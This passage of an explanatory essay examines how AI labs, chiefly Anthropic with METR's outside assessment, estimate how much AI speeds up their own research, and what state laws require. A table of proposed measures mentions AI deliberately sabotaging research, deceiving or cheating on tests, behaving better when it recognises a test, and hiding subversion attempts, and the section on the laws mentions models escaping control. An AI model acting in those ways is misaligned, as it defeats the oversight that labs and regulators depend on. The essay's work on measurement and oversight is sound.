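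Such experiments have become harder to repeat because they require developers to do some tasks without AI, and many no longer want to. In a later trial, developers tended to leave out the tasks where they expected AI to help most, so METR (2026) thinks its estimate of the speedup was probably too low. Recent experiments therefore probably underestimate the speedup, while surveys probably overestimate it.

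By October 2026, Anthropic's staff reported, on average, in informal Slack polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what they had reported for another model a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Staff answered the polls by clicking emoji, and METR treated the result as very weak evidence.

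### From faster workers to faster progress

Even if employees really did work four times as fast, the company's models would not improve four times as fast. Research also needs computing power for experiments, which doesn't grow just because people type faster. Redwood estimates the effect with a formula:

research pace = L^0.55 × C^0.45

Here L is how many times faster all employees work, and C is the increase in computing power for experiments. If L is 4 and C stays at 1, research goes about 2.15 times as fast. Redwood attributes roughly two thirds of AI progress to research on better methods and one third to larger training runs, which faster employees don't affect. Overall progress would then be about 1.75 times as fast (2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3). To double the speed of overall progress, employees would have to work about 5.3 times as fast.

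Redwood guessed these exponents, and it also considers 0.7 or 0.3 somewhat plausible for L, with the exponent for C adjusted to match. With those values, the same fourfold gain would make overall progress about 2.1 or 1.3 times as fast. Two people could therefore accept the same survey result and disagree about whether Anthropic had doubled its pace.

Anthropic seems to have used a different calculation. It wrote in the Mythos Preview system card that doubling its progress would take a productivity gain of about 40x, roughly ten times the 4x it observed. Redwood thinks a true 40x gain would do much more than double progress, and notes that another public model, by the AI Futures Project, requires only about 8x. Anthropic may have a better model that it hasn't published, or it may privately regard the 4x figure as little more than a vague impression. Redwood asked it to explain which.

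Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the speedup without opinion surveys. In a July 2026 note, he started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI sped up nothing else. Under a standard economic model, their total output would then be 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times its old level.

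Researchers' total output comes out nearly the same whether or not extra code can make up for a lack of other work. If it can't, they will have moved time from coding to whatever holds them up. To produce eight times the code in less time, they must then be coding far more than eight times as fast, which roughly offsets the bottleneck.

A more serious problem is that the amount of useful code may not have grown eightfold along with the number of lines. Developers in METR's early-2025 experiment wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI, though this estimate is very uncertain. Correcting for that lowers Kwa's figure to around 2. Researchers may also be writing programs they enjoy but that contribute little. Kwa considered about 2.5 a reasonable central estimate. He presented this as his own opinion, which some colleagues disagreed with, and said that Claude had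 checked the mathematics but no second person had.

Using Redwood's exponents, Kwa converts an output of 2.8 into a research pace of about 1.77. This is close to Redwood's 1.75 but covers only research. If a third of progress comes from larger training runs, as Redwood assumes, Kwa's figure for overall progress is about 1.5. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic reached a similar result by its own methods that September, when the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 or more.

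### Code share and the automation index

The code that Kwa used came from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. Anthropic also said there that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May. That share is easy to count but is weak evidence of speed. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people had so much code to review that reviewing had become the bottleneck.

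In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing an index of how much of its AI research and development is automated. With people supervising, Claude "led" 26 percent of this work in August, up from about 1 percent early in the year, and it worked with people on more than 90 percent. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that the index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI, and that Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work.

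Anthropic acknowledged that it had used its own models to make the ratings. A model could easily misjudge who led a project, for instance if people chose the idea in an unrecorded conversation. The rise from 1 to 26 percent is better evidence than the 26 percent itself, because a constant bias would affect both ratings. Converting either figure into a speedup requires knowing which work Claude led. If people were never waiting for that work, the company may have gained very little time.

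### Judging progress against a threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for research speedup, which the company reaches when AI doubles the pace at which its models' capabilities improve. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company plans by then to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development. Finding that it had crossed the threshold would therefore commit it to expensive work, which gives it a possible motive not to check.

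In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic called the speedup from AI significant but put it below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

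METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring," as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they might already have crossed the threshold.

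Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its private estimate, but readers could not have guessed from it how close the estimate was to 2. The company had the estimate and did not publish it, so this is a case of secrecy, or at least selective disclosure, rather than ignorance.

METR learned of the private estimate because Anthropic invited it in. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and saw test scores for unreleased models, headcounts, records of computing power and surveys broken down by team. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version.

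The result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared on November 5. Its main published evidence is an index that combines a model's scores on many tests into a single number. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they had risen before. Anthropic had already reported a ratio of 1.7 in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's ratio was higher because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

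| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| METR, main analysis with unreleased models | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, other reasonable ways to analyze the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR, overall judgment from all its evidence | About 2, possibly nearer 1.3 or 3 |

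The confidence interval understates the uncertainty in the main result because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also tried different assumptions about how hard the test questions are, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The index covers only well-defined tasks that are easy to grade, and models may have improved less at open-ended research. Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow before October 2025, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison.

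### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

A company's models can improve faster for reasons unrelated to its researchers' use of AI. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of progress across the field. It attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. This new kind of model could have sped up progress even if no researcher had used AI.

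Anthropic made a similar argument about its jump in progress in spring 2026. *Over eight months of progress in two* notes that the company credited Mythos Preview's gains to human work but wouldn't share details. Anthropic added that even if AI had caused the jump, it was an earlier model, not the one it was assessing. Redwood thought this was backward, since a newer, more capable model should speed up research even more.

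METR confidently ruled out one alternative explanation, that Anthropic had increased its training computing power faster than before. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other factors had played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration was due to AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas. Another thought the biggest factor was probably hiring.

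If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level, just short of the threshold. But Anthropic's staff already used AI in the earlier period, and credited Claude with a 20 percent productivity gain in 2024 and a 50 percent gain in August 2025. If METR's estimates are right, the speedup compared with having no AI should therefore be somewhat higher than 1.8. The published data are not enough to calculate how much higher.

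Readers can't check METR's 80 percent figure either. METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal." Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, accepted that the cuts made the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said Anthropic made them because the information had commercial value and competitors could use it to speed up their own research. He also wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research "but it's hard to say exactly how much."

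The commercial reason is believable, because a list of what made research faster would be valuable to any competitor. It is less convincing for the central estimate in the August report, because a single number near 2 would hardly help a competitor.

### Anthropic's November determination

Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its planned public share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9 it released Claude Mythos 5.2 and wrote in the system card that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." The next day it amended the prospectus to say that it had now met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the system card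 is about a single model and the prospectus is about the company's research as a whole.

This is strong evidence against the idea that Anthropic avoids a firm-wide estimate to escape its own commitments. Its leaders made a judgment about the whole company that was inconvenient for them. But they made it five days after METR's assessment and nine days before the shares began trading. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. A company that has told investors about a threshold may therefore be safer admitting that it has crossed it. A lab with no outside evaluators and no plans to sell shares would have been under less pressure to admit this.

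Anthropic also had people who worked on the measurement. METR believed that the two employees it dealt with most closely knew more about measuring the acceleration of Anthropic's research than anyone else at the company. It is therefore implausible that Anthropic was totally ignorant, although its leaders could still be unsure whether the right number is 1.5 or 2.5. The public has much less information: polls with loosely worded questions, an index that Anthropic's own models rated, and an outside assessment with most of the best evidence removed.

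### Other AI labs

METR's assessment covered only Anthropic. OpenAI has described its progress mainly by what its systems can do. In September 2026 it announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated research intern, a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI must have tested its systems on research tasks to make the September announcement, but a lab can run such tests without working out how much faster its research has become.

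Google's Logan Kilpatrick said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement," meaning AI that helps to build better AI. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes the remark but gives no supporting measurement. Kilpatrick may have based it on internal figures or only on an impression.

If Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI publishes no figure for its research speedup, outsiders can't tell whether it has a careful internal estimate, a rough one or none. Before METR read Anthropic's private risk report, outsiders could not have known that it contained a central estimate just below 2.

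## How an AI lab could lack a firm-wide estimate

The idea that an AI lab might avoid estimating its research speedup is an inference from what car makers, banks and hospitals have done. None of the evidence about labs described so far shows one doing this deliberately, and Anthropic, the best-documented lab, has an estimate. But a lab could end up without an estimate in the same ways that other organizations lost track of information, and each of these can also happen for ordinary reasons.

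### An invented lab

Suppose that a typical research project at an invented lab took 100 days before its staff used AI.

| Activity | Days before AI | Speedup from AI | Days now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 | 5x | 8 |
| Design and analysis | 25 | 1.25x | 20 |
| Waiting for computers | 25 | None | 25 |
| Review | 10 | None | 10 |
| Whole project | 100 | About 1.6x | 63 |

The new times add up to 0.08 + 0.20 + 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.63 of the old total, so the overall speedup is 1/0.63, or about 1.6x. Each group can truthfully report its own speedup even though nobody has the overall figure. The team that builds the coding tools can report 5x, the scientists who design experiments can report 1.25x, and the reviewers and the people who run the computers can report no change.

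Even someone who collected all four figures could easily get the total wrong. The simple average of the figures is about 2.1, and the average weighted by how many days each part of the project used to take is about 2.7. Both are too high, because faster coding can't save more than the 40 days that coding used to take. If AI did the coding instantly, the project would still take 55 days, a speedup of 1.8x. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. According to The Next Web, Anthropic described its shortage of code reviewers as a textbook example of it.

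The total also changes when the lab moves its computing power around or its staff take on new kinds of work.

| Change to the invented lab | Days now | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| The lab buys more computers, which halves the waiting | 50.5 | 1.98x |
| AI agents use computers that experiments need, and waiting rises to 35 days | 73 | 1.4x |
| Researchers spend seven more days checking the AI's work | 70 | 1.4x |
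| Researchers run extra experiments that take 17 days | 80 | 1.25x |

Even without AI, the extra computers would have cut the original project to 87.5 days, so AI's contribution is 87.5 divided by 50.5, or about 1.7x. The 1.98x figure measures how much faster the lab has become overall, including the effect of the extra computers.

The extra experiments are harder to account for. If the lab finishes projects 1.25 times as fast and the extra experiments make each project 30 percent more valuable, its research progresses about 1.6 times as fast (1.25 × 1.3). But the lab can't check the 30 percent figure against its usage logs. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop held in July 2025, describes one version of this as the "expanding pie" model, in which researchers keep finding, as AI takes over some activities, that progress requires new contributions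 that AI can't yet make.

The calculation also assumes that a researcher does nothing while she waits for a computer. If she works on a second project instead, each project needs only 38 days of her attention, down from 75. She could then finish almost twice as many projects, if the computers could handle them.

### Teams that see only their own part

AI labs have better reasons than most companies to limit what their teams share with each other, because a competitor could copy whatever makes their research faster. In his statement on METR's assessment, reproduced by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish said that publishing exactly what drives the speedup could also worsen safety risks by giving other developers a roadmap for going faster. He was talking about publication, but a lab that worries about leaks could reasonably limit what its own engineers see for the same reason.

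In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 measures for labs to track, and they rate how sensitive each one is. They rate the distribution of computing power as highly sensitive because that distribution reveals a company's resources and how productively it does research. The people who run the computers at the invented lab might therefore have good reason not to tell the coding team how long everyone waits.

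Security can explain why most employees don't know the firm-wide speedup, but it doesn't explain well why leaders don't, since they could give a few trusted people access to everything. Anthropic opened its internal records to outsiders from METR, so a lab that wanted an estimate could presumably do the same for its own staff.

Narrow roles also affect what people notice. Chan and colleagues point out that staff may stop reporting the gain from automating a task once they no longer consider it part of their job. Someone who joined the invented lab this year may never have coded there without AI, and would have little idea whether AI makes coding three or five times as fast.

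### Records that nobody combines

Much of the relevant data already exists. A lab's human resources department knows how many researchers the lab employs, and its finance department knows how much it spends on staff and computers. Chan and colleagues think labs probably track their computing power carefully, because they have to plan large training runs months ahead. For headcount, a lab would mostly need to combine and present existing records, while for computing power it would also have to sort the jobs by purpose.

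At Wells Fargo, adding up the dismissals in different files produced the missing total, but a lab can't calculate its research speedup just by adding up its records. If a lab spends a growing share of its research budget on computers, AI may be doing more of the work, or the lab may be training larger models. To estimate the speedup from such records, somebody has to decide how much progress depends on people and how much on computing power, and the published formulas for this rest partly on guesses. A lab may not have assigned anyone to make the estimate because no department would know how.

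Making a firm-wide estimate may also seem a poor use of time. Toner and colleagues say that companies often lack incentives to put significant resources into collecting this kind of information.

The most direct method is a trial in which some researchers work without AI, but the lab would lose a lot of work. If the invented lab asked 20 researchers to give up AI for a month, they would get about 63 percent as much done, a loss of about seven researcher-months. The lab would also have to persuade them to take part, because developers have become reluctant to work without AI. The result might not apply to the whole lab either. Twenty people working slowly would leave the computers freer for everybody else, so the trial could miss the queues that form when everyone works fast.

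Without a trial, the lab has to compare its present pace with its past. It could reconstruct some of the missing history by working backwards, since eight days of coding at a 5x speedup would have taken 40 days by hand. But this assumes that the 5x figure is right and that researchers would have wanted the same code if they had to write it themselves.

A good record of its past pace would not be enough for a lab to estimate how much AI speeds up its research, either. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so a lab needs more and more help from AI just to maintain its new pace. Without AI, the lab might now be slower than it used to be, and comparing its current pace with its old one would then understate how much AI helps. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment of Anthropic.

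These are good reasons for an estimate to be rough but weaker reasons for not having one, because a lab can use surveys and existing records to produce a wide range and say how little it trusts the result.

### Impressions that nobody writes down

Researchers talk about how much AI helps them. At the closed 2025 workshop, a successful machine-learning researcher said that on well-chosen tasks AI could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of a leading AI company described using internal tools to generate about a thousand training environments for future models, far more than he could have made himself. Toner and colleagues list such impressions among the indicators that are easy to collect and especially valuable.

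At the invented lab, the research director might ask at a weekly meeting how much faster everything is going. Three team leaders say "maybe one and a half times," she agrees, and the meeting moves on. She now has a rough firm-wide estimate, but the lab has no record of it. If a safety reviewer later asks for the company's estimate, she can say that nobody has made one, which is formally true. The lab wouldn't need a rule against taking notes for this to happen, and GM's engineers had no such rule either.

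Most people wouldn't write down a remark like that, and for good reason, since a guess can look much more solid in a document than in conversation. Redwood Research wrote that if Anthropic didn't think its surveys were very informative about the speedup, it could reasonably leave them out of its system cards.

Unrecorded opinions may be more accurate than recorded figures. After Anthropic published the median answer of 4x from a quick poll of its staff, a Redwood author thought that employees who had considered the question in some detail would put the gain closer to 1.5x. If he was right, the better estimate went unrecorded. Redwood asked Anthropic to state the company's own view and those of key individuals such as co-founder Jared Kaplan, with precise definitions. Redwood was more interested in the views of people who understood the question than in an unbiased sample of staff.

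### A threshold that needs no figure

A lab that has promised to act when its speedup reaches 2 only needs to know whether the speedup is still below 2. At the invented lab, an analyst could show this from the fact that everything except coding takes 55 days. That limits the speedup to 1.8x however good the coding tools become, so the analyst doesn't need to measure them. This argument is sound and takes much less work than an estimate. But it no longer holds if the lab buys enough computers to shorten those 55 days substantially, and managers who have heard only "below 2" won't know how close the speedup is to 2.

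Cotra describes the two conditions in the version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The second is that the acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs. Anthropic can judge both conditions without settling on a central estimate. It also has to decide which earlier period to compare against and what counts as plausible.

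Excluding computing power makes sense if the aim is to isolate the effect of AI, but research can then become much faster before a lab reaches the threshold. Kwa considers a lab whose computing power grows eightfold in two years while AI multiplies its researchers' output by about 3.5. He estimates that research there would be about five times as fast when AI's own contribution reached a factor of 2.

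A lab can define a threshold without referring to a speedup. OpenAI's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, as Chan and colleagues quote it, is met if a model's impact is equivalent to giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant." OpenAI could check this by testing the model on an engineer's tasks, without working out how fast its research is going.

A company may need little information to judge whether a model meets a threshold, as Anthropic's survey of 16 staff about Claude Opus 4.6 shows. The survey was about automation rather than speedup, and its most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the lowest answer available was "Unlikely within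 3 mo (<50% chance)," so staff who put the chance at 1 percent would have chosen the same answer as staff who put it at 49 percent. The responses were enough for Anthropic to say that staff didn't think the model met the threshold, but they could not show that the risk was very low.

The wording may also have encouraged low answers. The survey's introduction called it a main input for ruling a higher safety level in or out, and the table with the key question asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months.

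Five of the 16 nevertheless gave a higher answer at first. Anthropic sent direct messages to those five. Four then chose the lowest option, and one never directly answered the question. Anthropic said they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. But if five people misunderstood the question, some of the other 11 may have too, and Anthropic did not check their answers in the same way. The follow-up was therefore likely to lower the result, whether or not anyone intended it to.

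A company can also withhold a figure it has by stating only that the figure is below a threshold, as Anthropic did in its public risk report of August 2026. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

### Disagreement over what to measure

Executives who all want an estimate may still not agree on one because they mean different things by "productivity gain". Redwood Research points out that having ten times as many employees is worth much less than having the current ones work ten times as fast. Ten people can't each know everything the others are thinking, and they can't finish a series of dependent experiments in a tenth of the time one person would need.

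How much faster researchers must work to double overall progress also depends on the model used. Cotra calculates that they would at first need to work roughly four to nine times as fast, and perhaps ten times as fast after several months, as the easy ideas run out. The last figure is close to the gain of about 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls. Redwood's formula gives 5.3 times. If a lab accepted its staff's answers, a manager using Redwood's formula would conclude that research had sped up far more than a manager using Cotra's would.

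More data might not resolve the disagreement. At the 2025 workshop, Toner and colleagues found that people who expected rapid progress and people who expected a plateau could both explain away evidence against their view. When AI automates more tasks, the first group expects it to automate the rest, while the second thinks it has automated the easy ones and will soon get stuck. METR also reports that much of the evidence Anthropic removed from the published assessment had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it.

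Forecasts by well-informed people also varied. The blogger thezvi writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026.

A lab could therefore struggle to agree on a single number even if no one wanted to avoid having one. But a firm-wide estimate can be a range, and METR published a range despite facing the same disagreements.

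### Why a lab would want the figure

Labs spend a lot on computers and would like to know where the money helps most. At the invented lab, making the coding tools twice as fast would save four days per project, while buying enough computers to halve the waiting would save 12.5 days. An executive who has heard only about the 5x speedup in coding might invest in the coding tools instead, and that mistake could cost the lab more than the measurement would.

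To make that decision, however, the executive needs to know which activity is delaying the others, not that the whole project is 1.6 times as fast. A lab has stronger business reasons to measure each activity than to combine the measurements, so even a well-run lab could have excellent figures for every team and lack an overall one.

The firm-wide total is more useful for planning because it helps a lab judge when its next model will be ready, how many people to hire and how soon it will need better security. McCandlish said that Anthropic had started working with METR because it expected progress to continue accelerating, and that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis of its pace of progress within weeks (ETV Bharat reproduced the statement on November 6). Anthropic also wrote in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that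 measuring this takes direct evidence from inside the companies.

A high figure may also appeal to investors and job applicants. Toner and colleagues note that companies may share information selectively to support a story that attracts investment. Chan and colleagues expect labs to publicize strong results when recruiting. Chan and colleagues also warn that companies could understate how much they have automated because they fear government intervention.

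The same lab may therefore want to report a large speedup to one audience and a small one to another. Without a firm-wide estimate, it can do both truthfully, and nobody has to explain how the two claims fit together. The invented lab, for example, could tell investors that AI has made coding five times as fast and tell safety reviewers that research is less than twice as fast.

### Signs of avoidance

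A missing estimate is stronger evidence of avoidance when it would have been cheap to make. Chan and colleagues rate staff surveys and the share of research spending that goes to computers as highly feasible, and controlled comparisons of people working with and without AI as moderately feasible. A lab that has never run such a comparison may just be saving money, but cost is a less convincing explanation if the lab also has no survey and no breakdown of its spending.

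The table lists signs that would point to avoidance, each with the innocent explanation that an investigator should check. All of the signs are hypothetical except the selective follow-up in Anthropic's survey.

| Sign | Innocent explanation to check |
|---|---|
| The lab cancels a regular survey after the answers rise | Staff had tired of it, or the lab replaced it with something better |
| Leaders refuse an offer to combine the data | The person offering lacked clearance, and somebody with clearance got the job |
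| Investors receive a precise estimate and safety reviewers receive none | The investors' figure covers only one activity, such as coding |
| Managers question only the high answers in a survey | They also checked a sample of the low answers |
| The lab changes its definition as the figure nears a threshold | The new definition is better, and the lab recalculated its old figures |
| Managers tell staff to discuss the speedup only in person | They treat other commercial secrets in the same way |

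The most telling sign would be a company giving investors and safety reviewers different information when both had asked for the same quantity. A speedup is equally hard to measure for either group, so a company that can measure it for a share sale can also measure it for a safety review. Anthropic doesn't show this pattern. It had already put a central estimate in the private version of its risk report when it addressed its threshold in its prospectus.

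A cancelled survey is harder to interpret, and outsiders may never hear of it. Chan and colleagues mention survey fatigue as one of the main difficulties with surveying staff regularly, so response rates would help explain a cancellation. If response rates were falling before the speedup estimates rose, fatigue is the more likely reason.

A lab's reaction to advice can be revealing because there is a record of when the lab received it. In its review of the Opus 4.6 survey, METR recommended a larger sample, more neutral wording and either an option such as "<1% chance" or a blank space for any percentage. Changing the wording and the answer format would take almost no effort. If a lab received this advice and still asked only whether the chance was below 50 percent, it could hardly blame the difficulty of measurement.

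## Rules and proposals that would require measurement

Anyone who sells an American house built before 1978 must tell the buyer about any lead paint they know of, but they don't have to test for it. Sellers may prefer not to test, because one test could oblige them to warn every buyer. A water utility, by contrast, has to test for lead by sampling its customers' taps.

The seller has a duty to disclose what it knows, while the utility has a duty to find out. If a law made AI labs report any estimate they had made of their research speedup, only labs with an estimate would bear the cost. In the dust example above, such a cost made ignorance the better choice for the firm. If the law instead made every lab produce an estimate, a lab could no longer save money by not making one, unless the fine for ignoring the law was very small.

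### What a lab could measure

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 measures that would track how much AI research is automated, how fast AI is improving and whether people can still oversee the work. The labs hold most of the data, but outsiders could help with some of it.

| Measure | What it covers | Who could collect it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on research tasks | How well AI does tasks such as replicating a paper | Labs and outside testers | Real research is messier, and answers may leak into training data |
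| Human comparisons | How people, AI and mixed teams do on the same tasks | Labs and outside researchers | Results depend on which people and tasks the testers choose |
| Planted sabotage | Share of deliberate sabotage by AI that a lab catches | Labs | AI following orders to misbehave may act differently from AI that does so unprompted |
| Misalignment tests | How readily AI deceives, cheats or sabotages | Labs and outside testers | Models may recognize a test and behave better |
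| Computing efficiency | Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given score | Labs | Better data or larger training runs can also cause the fall |
| Staff surveys | How much staff think AI helps them | Labs, with questions from outsiders | People misjudge their own gains |
| AI in major decisions | AI's part in decisions such as starting a training run | Labs, reporting confidentially to governments | Staff may play down AI's role to protect their reputations |
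| Researchers' time | Hours spent coding, planning or checking AI's work | Labs, with software from outsiders | Software misses thinking done away from a screen |
| Defects in AI's work | Share of AI-written code and analysis with faults | Labs | Checks that catch human errors may miss AI's errors |
| Subversion incidents | Attempts by AI to undermine real research | Labs, reporting confidentially to governments | AI may hide its attempts, and confusion can look like subversion |
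| Headcount and performance | Number of researchers and differences in their output | Labs, or outsiders using public profiles | Funding and the job market also affect hiring |
| Use of computing power | Shares that go to training, experiments, staff and customers | Labs, with rough estimates by outsiders | Customer demand also changes the shares |
| Capital share | Computing costs as a percentage of research spending | Labs, reporting confidentially to governments | Chip prices, larger training runs and waste also raise it |
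| Permission lists | What AI may do without human approval | Labs | Staff may grant exceptions or approve requests without reading them |

Capital share is easy to calculate but hard to interpret. Suppose a lab spends $600 million on computing and $400 million on staff, so its capital share is 60 percent. If it replaces $100 million worth of staff with AI agents that cost the same to run, the share rises to 70 percent. If it instead keeps all its staff and spends another $600 million on a larger training run, the share rises to 75 percent, although AI is doing no more of the research than before. A regulator could tell these cases apart by also asking how the lab uses its computing power.

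To track researchers' time, a lab would install software that classifies their activities from what is on their screens. Chan and colleagues would regard a shift from writing code to directing and checking AI as strong evidence of automation. But this shift would not show whether the research had become faster. Employees might also object to the surveillance.

For each subversion incident, a lab would record what the AI tried to do, how staff discovered it, how serious it was and whether the AI seemed to be pursuing a goal or had just misunderstood its instructions. A lab that monitors its AI more closely will probably find more incidents, so if regulators judged labs by the raw count, the most careful lab could appear the most dangerous, and the others would have a reason to monitor less closely.

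None of the 14 measures is a firm-wide estimate of research speedup. Computing efficiency measures progress directly, but it doesn't show how much of the progress is due to AI. Chan and colleagues also warn that automation and speed may not rise together. Suppose a project used to take 100 days, and AI now does everything instantly except choosing the research direction, which takes a person 10 days. The project is 10 times as fast as it was without AI. If AI then learns to choose the direction in one day, the project becomes 100 times as fast, while the automation share rises only from 90 to 100 percent.

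Toner and colleagues found a similar problem with tests of AI's research skills. They arrange these skills in a ladder, from engineering up to conducting experiments, proposing ideas and finally setting a research strategy. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs, and progress there may not be visible until shortly before AI can do the whole job. They suggest watching how quickly AI climbs the lower rungs instead. They also suggest asking labs how far their internal models are ahead of the ones they sell, and what share of research improvements would merit naming AI as first author.

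Toner and colleagues concluded in their January 2026 report that the public depended almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies." Anthropic has published much more since then, including its automation index, but it did so voluntarily.

### What the laws require

Three American states have adopted laws on the most advanced AI models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, is in force. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, became law in July 2026, but its main duties begin in 2028. The European Union has its AI Act of 2024 and a voluntary code of practice that companies can use to show they comply with the act.

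| Rule | Must a lab estimate its research speedup? | Must it assess risks from internal use? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No | Yes, by a method the lab chooses |
| New York, RAISE Act | Apparently not | Apparently much as in California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | No | Yes, as in California, with a yearly outside audit |
| EU AI Act | No | Only in part, because some internal use may fall outside the law |
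| EU code of practice | No | In part, and the ability to automate AI research is one possible source of risk |

SB 53 places its strictest requirements on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. But the law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The AI must also contribute to the incident in one of a few ways, such as helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Tripling the speed of research may make such an incident more likely but is not one itself, so a lab can assess these risks without estimating its speedup.

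California also requires large developers to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. This requires only disclosure, so a lab that has made no assessment has nothing to summarize. A lab that never assessed internal use would have trouble showing that it followed its framework, but labs decide how thorough their assessments are. The public doesn't see the summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law.

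SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but excuses those that were made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. A lab that had never estimated its speedup might sincerely tell the public that AI had barely changed its research. To apply the exception, a court would also have to decide whether saying so without checking was reasonable.

The law does let the state fine a large developer up to $1 million for each failure to follow its own framework. If a lab's framework commits it to checking whether AI has doubled the pace of its progress, skipping the check could break the law. A lab whose framework never mentions speedup has no such duty, which gives labs a reason to leave the subject out. The fine is also a weak deterrent, since $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue.

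New York amended the RAISE Act before it took effect. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the amended act as closer to SB 53. The most relevant difference from SB 53 is that a new state office can make rules under the act (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The office could ask labs for measurements without another law, if its powers allow that.

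Illinois copied the California provisions on internal use almost word for word and added an annual independent audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says neither California nor New York requires one, although Capitol News Illinois (2026) reported that New York's version required a single audit when a developer first qualified. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected to the Illinois audit.

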